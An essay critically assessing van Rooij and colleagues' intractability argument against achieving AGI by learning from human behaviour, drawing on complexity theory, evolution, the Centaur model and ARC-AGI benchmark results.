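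A fast program can also be very hard to find. Suppose a school must fit 40 exams into three time slots so that no student has two at once. Once the timetable exists, a student can look up an exam in a second. Making the timetable is the three-colour map puzzle again, with exams as territories, shared students as borders and slots as colours. There are about 12 quintillion ways to assign the exams, and trying them all at a billion a second would take 385 years. Good solvers can handle 40 exams easily, but nobody knows a method that is fast for every large timetable.

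The same thing happens with learning. In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest studied a neural network with only three units, two of which read the inputs while the third combines their results. With 100 inputs, running the network takes about 200 multiplications. But deciding whether any setting of its numbers fits a given list of examples is NP-complete. (As with Hirahara's sources, the small size is part of the difficulty, and a larger network can sometimes fit the same examples easily.)

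The paper's position is consistent. Running a mind means responding to one situation, while finding its program means inferring it from behaviour across many situations, and these tasks can differ enormously in difficulty.

The position is consistent, but it may still be false. The rule that sorts images by brightness is also quick to run, and a learner finds it almost at once. Whether a human mind is more like the exam timetable or the brightness rule depends on facts about people, which the theorem's proof doesn't use.

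### Makeism

Van Rooij and colleagues think that psychology went wrong by running computationalism together with another view, makeism. Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij (2025), in *Modern Alchemy*, divide it into three claims:

- (a) It is possible to make or remake cognition in a computer.
- (b) If we remake cognition, we can explain or understand it.
- (c) We can't explain or understand cognition unless we remake it.

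According to the 2024 paper, all makeists believe (b) and some also believe (c). Guest and colleagues find (c) in the work of the philosopher Marcin Miłkowski, who wrote in 2013 that the only way to be sure we understand a mechanism is to replicate it in a different medium.

The case against (b) is strong and doesn't need the theorem. Van Rooij and Guest (2026), in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, compare a program that predicts behaviour to a tide table. Sailors could predict the tides long before anyone could explain them, and a table can give the right water level for every hour without containing anything about the moon. A program that had learned to behave like a person might be a very large table of this kind. Finding parts of it that correlate with brain activity wouldn't settle the matter, since one can also correlate the parts of a digital clock with those of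 an analogue one.

Still, a replica would be useful because researchers could stop it, change one part and run it again thousands of times, which they can't do with a person. These experiments wouldn't amount to an explanation, but the paper's description of the engineering approach as a "theoretical dead-end" is too harsh given how useful they would be.

The paper cites the Ingenia theorem to reject (a), but the theorem covers only learning from samples, while (a) is about making cognition by any means.

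### Computation as a tool for theories

Van Rooij and colleagues want AI to help with stating theories precisely and finding out what they imply. One of their tools is the vision scientist David Marr's three levels of explanation. The computational level specifies the problem a capacity solves, the algorithmic level the steps for solving it, and the implementational level the physical parts that carry out those steps.

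One can solve the problem of sorting a hand of cards by inserting each card into its place or by repeatedly swapping neighbouring cards. Either method could run on a chip, in a brain or among a row of people holding the cards. If there are ten possible methods and ten ways to implement each, a sorted hand is compatible with 100 theories, and an experiment that compares two of them leaves the other 98 untested.

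Some candidate computations can't be what minds do, because they are intractable. Adolfi, van de Braak and Woensdregt (2024), in *From Empirical Problem-Solving to Theoretical Problem-Finding Perspectives on the Cognitive Sciences*, give an example from research on how languages evolve. Researchers simulate learners who pass a small language down a chain, usually with at most four words and four meanings, and see whether it develops the structure of real languages. Woensdregt and others showed in 2021 that the learning model in some of this work is intractable, so it can't scale up to the vocabulary of an adult speaker.

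The number of possible vocabularies grows quickly as words and meanings are added. If each word can have any, all or none of the meanings, four words and four meanings allow 65,536 vocabularies, few enough for a learner to consider each one. Ten words and ten meanings allow about 10³⁰, which is too many to check one by one.

Psychologists often answer such results by saying that people use heuristics, quick rules that don't always give the right answer. Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2012) call this kind of explanation dysfunctional. If a theory says that people solve a problem, a heuristic that doesn't solve it can't explain how they do. They recommend changing how the theory defines the problem instead. For the language models, this could mean limiting which vocabularies a learner considers.

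None of this requires AGI to be infeasible. A psychologist who expected it next year could use the same tools, for the same reasons.

### Does an inevitable invention need a procedure?

The paper's argument against calling AGI inevitable depends on the premise that such a claim requires a tractable procedure that provably finds a human-like system. But people can be justified in expecting something without such a procedure. In his Nobel lecture in December 1945, Alexander Fleming warned that careless dosing could make bacteria resistant to penicillin. He had good evidence, because it was easy to make bacteria resistant in the laboratory. Resistance later spread, although nobody had an algorithm that provably finds a resistance mutation whenever one exists.

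The demand is more reasonable if "inevitable" means "guaranteed". A company that promised to deliver AGI whatever human behaviour is like would need something close to a provable method. Refuting that promise would require establishing claim C, that every efficient learner fails on some source consistent with what we know about people. If "inevitable" only means "very likely", a refutation needs evidence about the odds, which a worst-case theorem doesn't provide.

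### Building a mind in pieces

An engineer might hope to avoid the difficulty by modelling memory, language, planning and so on separately. Van Rooij and colleagues reply that nobody could then join the pieces tractably. This reply assumes both that the whole task is intractable for human sources and that an engineer working piece by piece has no more information than Dr. Ingenia.

The clerk adds up the bits at 30 secret positions. Finding those positions from the final answers alone is very hard, but with the running totals a learner can identify each step separately, much as schools teach long division. Working in pieces is easy here because each piece comes with its own data. The original problem, which gives only the final answers, is still hard.

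Joining the parts of a mind can still be hard. If a mind has 50 parts with five possible settings each, and each part can be tuned separately, 250 trials are enough. If the right setting for each part depends on all the others, there are about 9 × 10³⁴ combinations. The authors suspect that minds are closer to the second case, because they consider even individual capacities such as language and reasoning to be domain-general, meaning that each draws on anything a person knows. This is a serious reason to doubt that a mind divides neatly into separate parts, but it is a claim about how minds work, and its importance doesn't depend on the theorem.

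### Children

Children acquire the program for human behaviour within a few years, which is puzzling if it is so hard to find. The paper's assumptions imply that a child's learning is also a computation, and the tractable cognition thesis implies that it is a fast one. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because children can interact with people and start with brains that evolution has shaped, so they don't face AI-by-Learning, the problem the theorem proves hard.

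There is a limit to how much they can start with. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters of two bits each, or roughly 775 megabytes. An adult brain has something like 100 trillion connections, so the genome can't list them one by one, even at a single bit each. General rules of growth and a great deal of experience must do the rest. (The comparison is rough, because a genome needs a living cell to read it, and an equivalent description in ordinary code could be longer.)

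Children also learn whichever of the world's roughly 7,000 languages they hear around them. Their learning method therefore works for a wide range of human sources, unlike the trivial method that always prints the same program P. This counts against extending claim C to learners that can interact with people.

So the reply that children don't learn from scratch defends the theorem but gives little support to the conclusion about AGI, because engineers don't have to start from scratch either. They can build in an inductive bias, let a system ask questions, and correct its answers. Nobody yet knows what bias children are born with, but the theorem doesn't show that this will remain unknown.

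### Evolution

If evolution gave children their head start, one can ask how evolution found it. Three of the Ingenia theorem's authors had already worked on a related question. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, examined three theories of how people choose sensible actions quickly:

- *Resource-rationality:* people weigh the benefits of further thought against its costs.
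- *The adaptive toolbox:* people use simple rules of thumb that suit their surroundings.
- *Massive modularity:* the mind consists entirely of specialised parts, each of which uses only a little information.

All three rely on evolution to supply the fast machinery. Rich and colleagues therefore defined the problem evolution would have to solve. The input describes the situations a creature may face, how it perceives them, what actions it can take, and how good each action is in each situation, scored from 0 to 1. It also specifies which kinds of mind are permitted. The task is to find a permitted mind whose average score reaches a given minimum without exceeding a limit on the resources it requires.

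They proved that this problem is intractable for all three theories. The proofs start from a puzzle in which you are given a list of permitted groups of three people, or trios, and must decide whether some of them together include everyone exactly once. For six people A to F and the trios ABC, CDE and DEF, the answer is yes, because ABC and DEF together include each person once. With many people and overlapping trios, the puzzle is NP-hard.

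In these models, minds that run quickly are hard to find. The opposite is true for classical rationality, the theory that people always choose the action with the highest expected value. A short, fixed program can do this by checking every combination of actions, so evolution would have little to search for, but the program is very slow to run. With 50 yes-or-no choices, it would have to check about 10¹⁵ combinations, which takes 13 days at a billion a second.

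Rich and colleagues add that neither random mutation nor cultural evolution escapes the limit because, by another standard conjecture, random search is no more powerful than other tractable computation. Their best guess about how minds exist anyway is that evolution shaped them only in part and left individuals to configure their own strategies. They also mention earlier research suggesting that the world must be "friendly", meaning that it tends to present solvable tasks.

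Peter Crockford and colleagues estimated in 2023 that at most about 10⁴⁰ cells have ever lived on Earth. If each had tried a different genetic sequence, they could have tried every sequence 66 letters long, but a human genome has three billion letters. So evolution can't have found the brain by blind search. Small changes must often have brought small improvements, which natural selection could accumulate.

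In 2020, an intractability proof, together with the existence of minds, suggested that the real world is easier than the worst case. The similar 2024 proof therefore can't show, by itself, that the real world is too hard for engineers.

Evolution is still a poor precedent for Dr. Ingenia. It took about four billion years, while some people expect AGI within decades. It also had no target, so a quite different intelligent animal would have been just as good a result, whereas Dr. Ingenia has to match the behaviour of one particular species from samples. The history of life is better evidence that *some* general intelligence is reachable than that imitation is a good way to reach it.

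### Routes that use other information

Guest and colleagues describe how Europeans learned to make porcelain. Wealthy buyers had owned Chinese pieces for centuries, and entrepreneurs tried to copy them with glass, soapstone and animal bones. The alchemist Johann Böttger made true porcelain in Saxony in 1708. In 1712 and 1722, the Jesuit missionary François Xavier d'Entrecolles wrote letters to France explaining how the potters of Jingdezhen worked.

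Guest and colleagues describe the European effort as a search through combinations of ingredients and methods. They use the story to argue that reverse engineering is the wrong model for studying minds, because nobody engineered them. The story also illustrates how much a searcher's chances depend on the available information. Dr. Ingenia is like a searcher who has plenty of cups but no letters. She can use any method to study the cups, but the theorem sets no limit on what someone with the letters could do.

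Designing a mind by hand would require a correct theory of how minds work. In a separate 2021 paper, Rich, de Haan, Todd Wareham and van Rooij found that inferring the processes behind behaviour stays hard even with complete, error-free data, according to Against Professional Philosophy's *Intractability in Cognitive Science* (2025). Van Rooij and Guest cite the 2021 paper when they say that no tractable account of capacities such as reasoning or planning will come from machine learning "or otherwise".

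That would rule out hand design only if the result applied to the minds people actually have, so this argument has the same gap as the Ingenia argument. Van Rooij and Guest also stress that cognitive science is itself a cognitive activity, with the same computational limits as any other, but they expect it to make slow progress by proposing theories and testing where they fail. If scientists can advance without an efficient and reliable procedure, the lack of one can't show that engineers will fail to make progress.

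Brain emulation would copy the brain's structure instead of inferring a program from behaviour. Its obstacles are mostly practical. In 2024 researchers published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many. A wiring diagram also leaves out much of what determines how each connection behaves. These obstacles may justify pessimism, but they are unrelated to NP-hardness.

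A system could also learn by trial and error rather than imitation, and it might then become as capable as a person without behaving like one. In 2016 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in a game where it played a move it had estimated a human would choose one time in 10,000. A brilliant move that no person would play falls outside Bₛ, so it counts as a mistake under the paper's definition. The paper uses the phrase "human-like or human-level" throughout, but its theorem covers only human-like behaviour.

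### Landgrebe and Smith's objection to AGI

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith also think AGI will never arrive, but their reasons are incompatible with the Ingenia theorem's setting. In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026), they argue that mathematics can't adequately model the human organism, and they explicitly deny that this is a claim about speed or hardware. Dr. Ingenia could succeed with unlimited time, whereas Landgrebe and Smith think no amount of computing would help her, because nobody can obtain the right model.

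Their argument relies on non-ergodic processes, in which the average for one case over time differs from the average across many cases at once. In an example they borrow from the physicist Ole Peters, each round of a gamble multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. Averaged over many players, wealth grows by 5 per cent a round. But one win and one loss leave a player with 0.9 of the original sum, so a typical player loses about 5 per cent a round and ends up with almost nothing.

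Landgrebe and Smith hold that human life is deeply non-ergodic, with contexts and intentions that keep changing. Machine learning assumes that future data will come from the same distribution as the training data. If the distribution keeps shifting, good results in training don't guarantee good results on new data. Van Rooij and colleagues assume the opposite, since their Dr. Ingenia samples from a fixed distribution D and knows that a suitable program exists.

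Mathematics can still describe a non-ergodic process. Peters's gamble, for example, is non-ergodic, but two lines of arithmetic describe it completely. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that such a simple example doesn't generalise to real complex systems, so their argument depends on the further claim that organisms lack the regularities a model would need. They support this claim with general features of complex systems, but they don't prove it.

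They also reject the argument that a computer could simulate a brain because brains are physical. They are materialists themselves, but they object that we can't know the brain's dynamics, because a full simulation would need the initial state of roughly 10²⁶ particles as well as the brain's surroundings. They don't say that the dynamics would be uncomputable if we knew them. They add that even a perfect simulation would reproduce only one possible course of events.

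An engineer may need to simulate only one course of events. A simulated person who made different choices from the original after the first minute would be useless for predicting the original, but would still behave like a person. The number of particles also matters only if thinking depends on the exact state of every particle. Brains keep working despite changes in temperature, caffeine and the constant replacement of their molecules, which suggests that a much coarser description might be enough.

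## Do present AI systems behave as the theorem predicts?

In the 2024 paper, van Rooij and colleagues also predict that existing AI systems will seem human-like in casual use and loose tests, but will behave very differently from people in rigorous tests and fail to meet even the theorem's low standard for human-likeness. They think this is already happening, and cite research on speech recognition and language comprehension in which closer testing showed that apparent similarities to people did not hold. They expect the cycle of claims and debunkings to continue until the field accepts that AI-by-Learning is intractable.

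In their 2026 article, van Rooij and Guest repeat the prediction in stronger terms. They write that the sun will die before machine learning produces AGI, and that careful tests or even common-sense questions are enough to unmask present systems. They make one exception in a footnote to the preprint, where they say that AI systems may predict or mimic people on "well-circumscribed tasks". The preprint's main text says that AI systems "cannot possibly" approximate human behaviour in any reliable way, while the published version says only that they can't realistically do so in a reliable, domain-general way. Van Rooij left out these qualifications in a June 2026 Radboud University press release, *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, where she said that however much technology companies spend on training, their systems "won't even be able to get close" to human-level cognition.

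### Ability and likeness

A system can do a task well in a way that no person would. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes a program that plays unfamiliar puzzle games without any learning. A human player looks at the screen and guesses what the coloured blocks are for, whereas the program keeps a map of the screens it has reached and the moves that connect them, and searches systematically from there. It solved a median of 30 out of 52 levels, far more than agents built on the leading language models of the time.

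*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of research on abstract puzzles, reports a finding that people and AI systems struggle with different tasks. An AI system could therefore match the average human score while getting quite different questions right.

Tests of ability therefore can't settle whether a system is human-like. They are relevant to van Rooij and colleagues' further claim that no system will be human-*level*, but the theorem covers only human-likeness.

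If nobody was trying to make AI systems resemble people, their failure to do so is weak evidence that they behave as the theorem predicts. Companies train chatbots to be correct and helpful, so a chatbot may be recognisable because it knows too much or never loses patience. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) finds that the best models can tell from a single text whether a person or a machine wrote it. But this doesn't show whether a learner that aimed only to imitate people, which is the kind the theorem describes, would also fail.

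### A model trained on human choices

Centaur comes much closer to Dr. Ingenia's project. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built it by training an existing language model, Meta's Llama 3.1, on the choices people made in psychology experiments. Their data set, Psych-101, covers 160 experiments, about 60,000 participants and more than ten million choices, all transcribed into plain English. The extra training took about five days on a single graphics processor. (Meta had of course already spent far more on Llama.)

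Participants' transcripts average about 4,200 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. At four characters a token, that is roughly 135,000 bits, so these situations are long by the theorem's measure, though very repetitive.

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90 per cent of the participants and tested it on the rest. For each choice, they took the negative natural logarithm of the probability Centaur had given to what the person did. The score is the average of these numbers, and lower is better. Spreading the probability evenly over two options scores 0.69, and spreading it evenly over more options scores worse.

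This is a much stricter measure than membership in Bₛ. On the earlier question, to which people say yes 99 times in 100, a program that gives yes a probability of 99 per cent averages 0.06, and one that gives it 50 per cent averages 0.69. A program that gives yes a probability of zero gets an infinitely bad score the first time anyone says yes.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
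| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Choice among three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training data | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

Psychologists designed the specialised models for particular kinds of experiment. Centaur beat them in all but one of the familiar experiments. Its score of 0.44 means that it typically assigned a probability of 64 per cent to the choice the person made, against 57 per cent for the specialised models. This is a real improvement, but it leaves a lot of behaviour unpredicted, and some of that may be impossible to predict.

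Predicting a person's next choice is easier when the model can see everything the person has done so far. Binz and colleagues therefore also ran Centaur in place of the participant, feeding its own choices back to it. In a gambling task with two options, it averaged 54.1 points and people averaged 52.8. They count the two as equivalent because the difference is reliably smaller than three points. That margin is generous, because the standard deviation of the human scores was 2.9. If those scores followed a bell curve, a player three points above the average would outscore about 85 per cent of people.

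A more informative result comes from the two-step task, in which a player chooses one of two spaceships, lands on one of two planets and looks for treasure. Each ship has a planet it usually flies to, but it sometimes goes to the other. After finding treasure on an unusual flight, some people choose the same ship again. Others work out that the other ship is more likely to take them back to that planet. Centaur's simulated players included both types and mixtures of the two, distributed roughly as they are among people, so Centaur had learned more than the behaviour of an average person.

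Centaur's results are hard to reconcile with the claim that AI systems fail to approximate human behaviour at all. Even the specialised models predicted behaviour better than random guessing, and Centaur did better still, for people who were not in its training data. Van Rooij and Guest can invoke their exception for well-circumscribed tasks, since a laboratory gamble is a very narrow kind of behaviour. But that exception creates a problem for their argument, because the proof's two-label sources are as narrow as any button-pressing experiment.

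### Where Centaur stops resembling people

According to a news article in Science (2025), critics found that Centaur could recall far more digits than a human and respond with superhuman reaction times. People can usually repeat back about seven digits. A simple test was enough to find this failure, which is the sort the 2024 paper predicts.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur's responses depend on what an experiment is about. They chose the four tasks on which it fitted people best and altered the transcripts in three ways. One version left out the instructions, another replaced them with an order to output the letter J every time, and the third kept only the sequence of choices.

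Centaur did worse with all three altered versions than with the original text. But without instructions, or with the false ones, it still beat the specialised models on all four tasks. Given only the sequence of choices, it beat them on two. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on superficial statistical cues, such as whether a person tends to repeat the last choice or switch.

The version with only the choices is good evidence that Centaur can get much of its accuracy from such cues. The false instruction is a less convincing test, because the participants never saw it and the transcript shows them pressing other keys as well as J. A sensible person asked to predict the next key would also conclude that the participant was ignoring the instruction. A fairer test would give the instruction to both real people and Centaur, let each produce a whole session, and compare the results. Liu and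 Ding say that their findings don't invalidate the general approach.

Other critics object that matching behaviour isn't enough. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argues that Centaur leads towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) grants that Centaur reproduces the human mixture of strategies in the two-step task, but notes that it has no explicit mechanism for the kind of planning some players use.

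Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2026), in *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models*, go further and deny that Centaur covers more than one task. They imagine a demon, named after the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, that can write a complete description of any task, including the procedure used to carry it out. In each of its 160 experiments, Centaur reads the beginning of a story about someone in an experiment and continues it by producing the next token. The demon would therefore judge all 160 to be the same task.

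This is a useful reminder that Centaur never takes part in the experiments. But the conclusion depends heavily on how much detail the demon includes in its description of the procedure. If it described people as networks of neurons that receive and send signals, gambling and solving logic puzzles would be a single task for them too. Orr and colleagues would reply that people use a different strategy for each, and that the demon can see those strategies. In that case, the demon should also look for different strategies inside Centaur's network before declaring all the tasks the same.

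These objections have little bearing on the theorem, because it defines human-like behaviour only by outputs. A system that perfectly continued stories about people would meet that definition.

Some evidence about behaviour gives van Rooij and colleagues more support. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) describes research that compared how people and AI systems go about a task as well as what they finally choose. Centaur behaved more like people than agents built on the most capable models did, but it was still distinguishable from people. When researchers trained a model directly on these measures of process, it became more human-like on the training tasks but hardly improved on new ones. If models have to be trained to resemble people one task at a time, this approach will not reproduce the whole of human behaviour.

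### Games without instructions

Tests of ability can show wide gaps too, though the gaps may not last. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced a set of small games designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, has a handful of possible moves, and must work out the rules and the goal without being told. The games contain no words or familiar symbols, so knowledge from the internet is of little use. Each game has at least six levels that build on one another.

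The score depends on how many moves a player needs compared with people seeing the game for the first time. Blind trial and error lowers the score because it adds moves, but thinking does not count against the player. Human testers could solve every game, while the best AI systems scored below 1 per cent in March 2026.

A score below 1 per cent describes the systems of a single month, so it is weaker support for the 2024 prediction than it appears. An earlier set of puzzles in the same series, from 2019, also remained difficult for AI systems for several years. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid into the second. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20 per cent of the hidden puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024, a technique in which a neural network keeps training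 during the test reached 53.5 per cent.

High scores also call for caution. In the older puzzles, numbers stand for colours, and Google's Gemini 3 used the correct colours in its reasoning although nobody had told it which number stood for which colour. The foundation infers that the model's training data contained a lot of material from those puzzles. A developer can also have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them and train on the correct solutions, so that little in the test is new to it. In the newer games, a perfect score would mean only that a system needed no more moves than people did, and the moves themselves could still differ.

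Van Rooij and colleagues say that the performance of AI systems "cannot scale up". The older puzzles show that a low score on a rigorous test doesn't necessarily mean the task is intractable, since a better method may raise the score. The authors could rightly answer that puzzles and games are narrow and have clear right answers, unlike a conversation or a friendship, but that would also mean that failures on them aren't evidence for the theorem.

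### Can the prediction fail?

Van Rooij and colleagues write that anyone who thinks their AI is very human-like is "not testing it critically enough". This is sensible advice, as Centaur's memory for digits shows. But treating it as an inference from the theorem makes the prediction very hard to refute, because any failed test counts as confirmation and any passed test is dismissed as not critical enough.

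Dismissing an apparent counterexample can be reasonable when a proof covers it. In 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved that no general method can divide an angle into three equal parts with only a compass and an unmarked ruler. Mathematicians who receive such a method therefore know that it contains a mistake before they read it. But some angles, such as a right angle, are easy to divide this way, and Wantzel's theorem is no reason to reject a construction for one of them. Similarly, the Ingenia theorem justifies rejecting a learner that is supposed to work on every source, but not one that is supposed to work on people.

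The prediction has three parts, which differ in how testable they are. The first, that systems miss the low bar, is easy to test. It is false if the bar is taken literally, because answering "I don't know" is enough to meet it on human data. The second, that systems impress in loose tests, is true, but everyone expects that, including people who think AGI is a year away. The third, that systems fail rigorous tests, is open-ended, because someone can always ask for another test, however many a system passes.

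Agreeing on the test beforehand could fix this. For example, expert judges could see 1,000 responses to everyday situations, half from people and half from a system, in random order, and the system would fail if a judge identified at least 527 correctly. A judge who only guessed would reach that number about 5 per cent of the time. A judge with a 55 per cent chance of identifying each response correctly would reach it about 93 per cent of the time.

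Even if human situations are unlimited in number, a random sample is enough, because AI-by-Learning averages over randomly drawn situations. Psychologists already collect something similar by prompting people at random moments of the day to report what they are doing. Recording the whole situation each time, including everything that affects the response, would be much harder.

A failed test would support the claim that learning human behaviour is intractable only if it fitted that explanation better than others. Present systems may differ from people because they have little data on private life or because companies reward them for being useful. If so, likeness should improve when the data and the rewards change. If the problem is intractability, the computing needed should instead become prohibitive as situations get more complex, even for systems trained purely to imitate. Researchers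 could test this by training imitators of increasing size and measuring how much computing each further gain in likeness requires. Binz and colleagues made a small start by also building a version of Centaur on a model with 8 billion parameters instead of 70 billion. It did well on experiments close to its training data but coped less well than the larger version with new ones. Two sizes are too few to show a trend, but this result does not suggest that the method has stopped improving.

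If a system passed an agreed test across a broad sample of human life, that would not refute the theorem, because the system's learning method could succeed on people and still fail on encrypted bits. But the paper's conclusion about AGI requires human behaviour to be among the sources on which every efficient learner fails, and one efficient learner that succeeded on it would show that it isn't.
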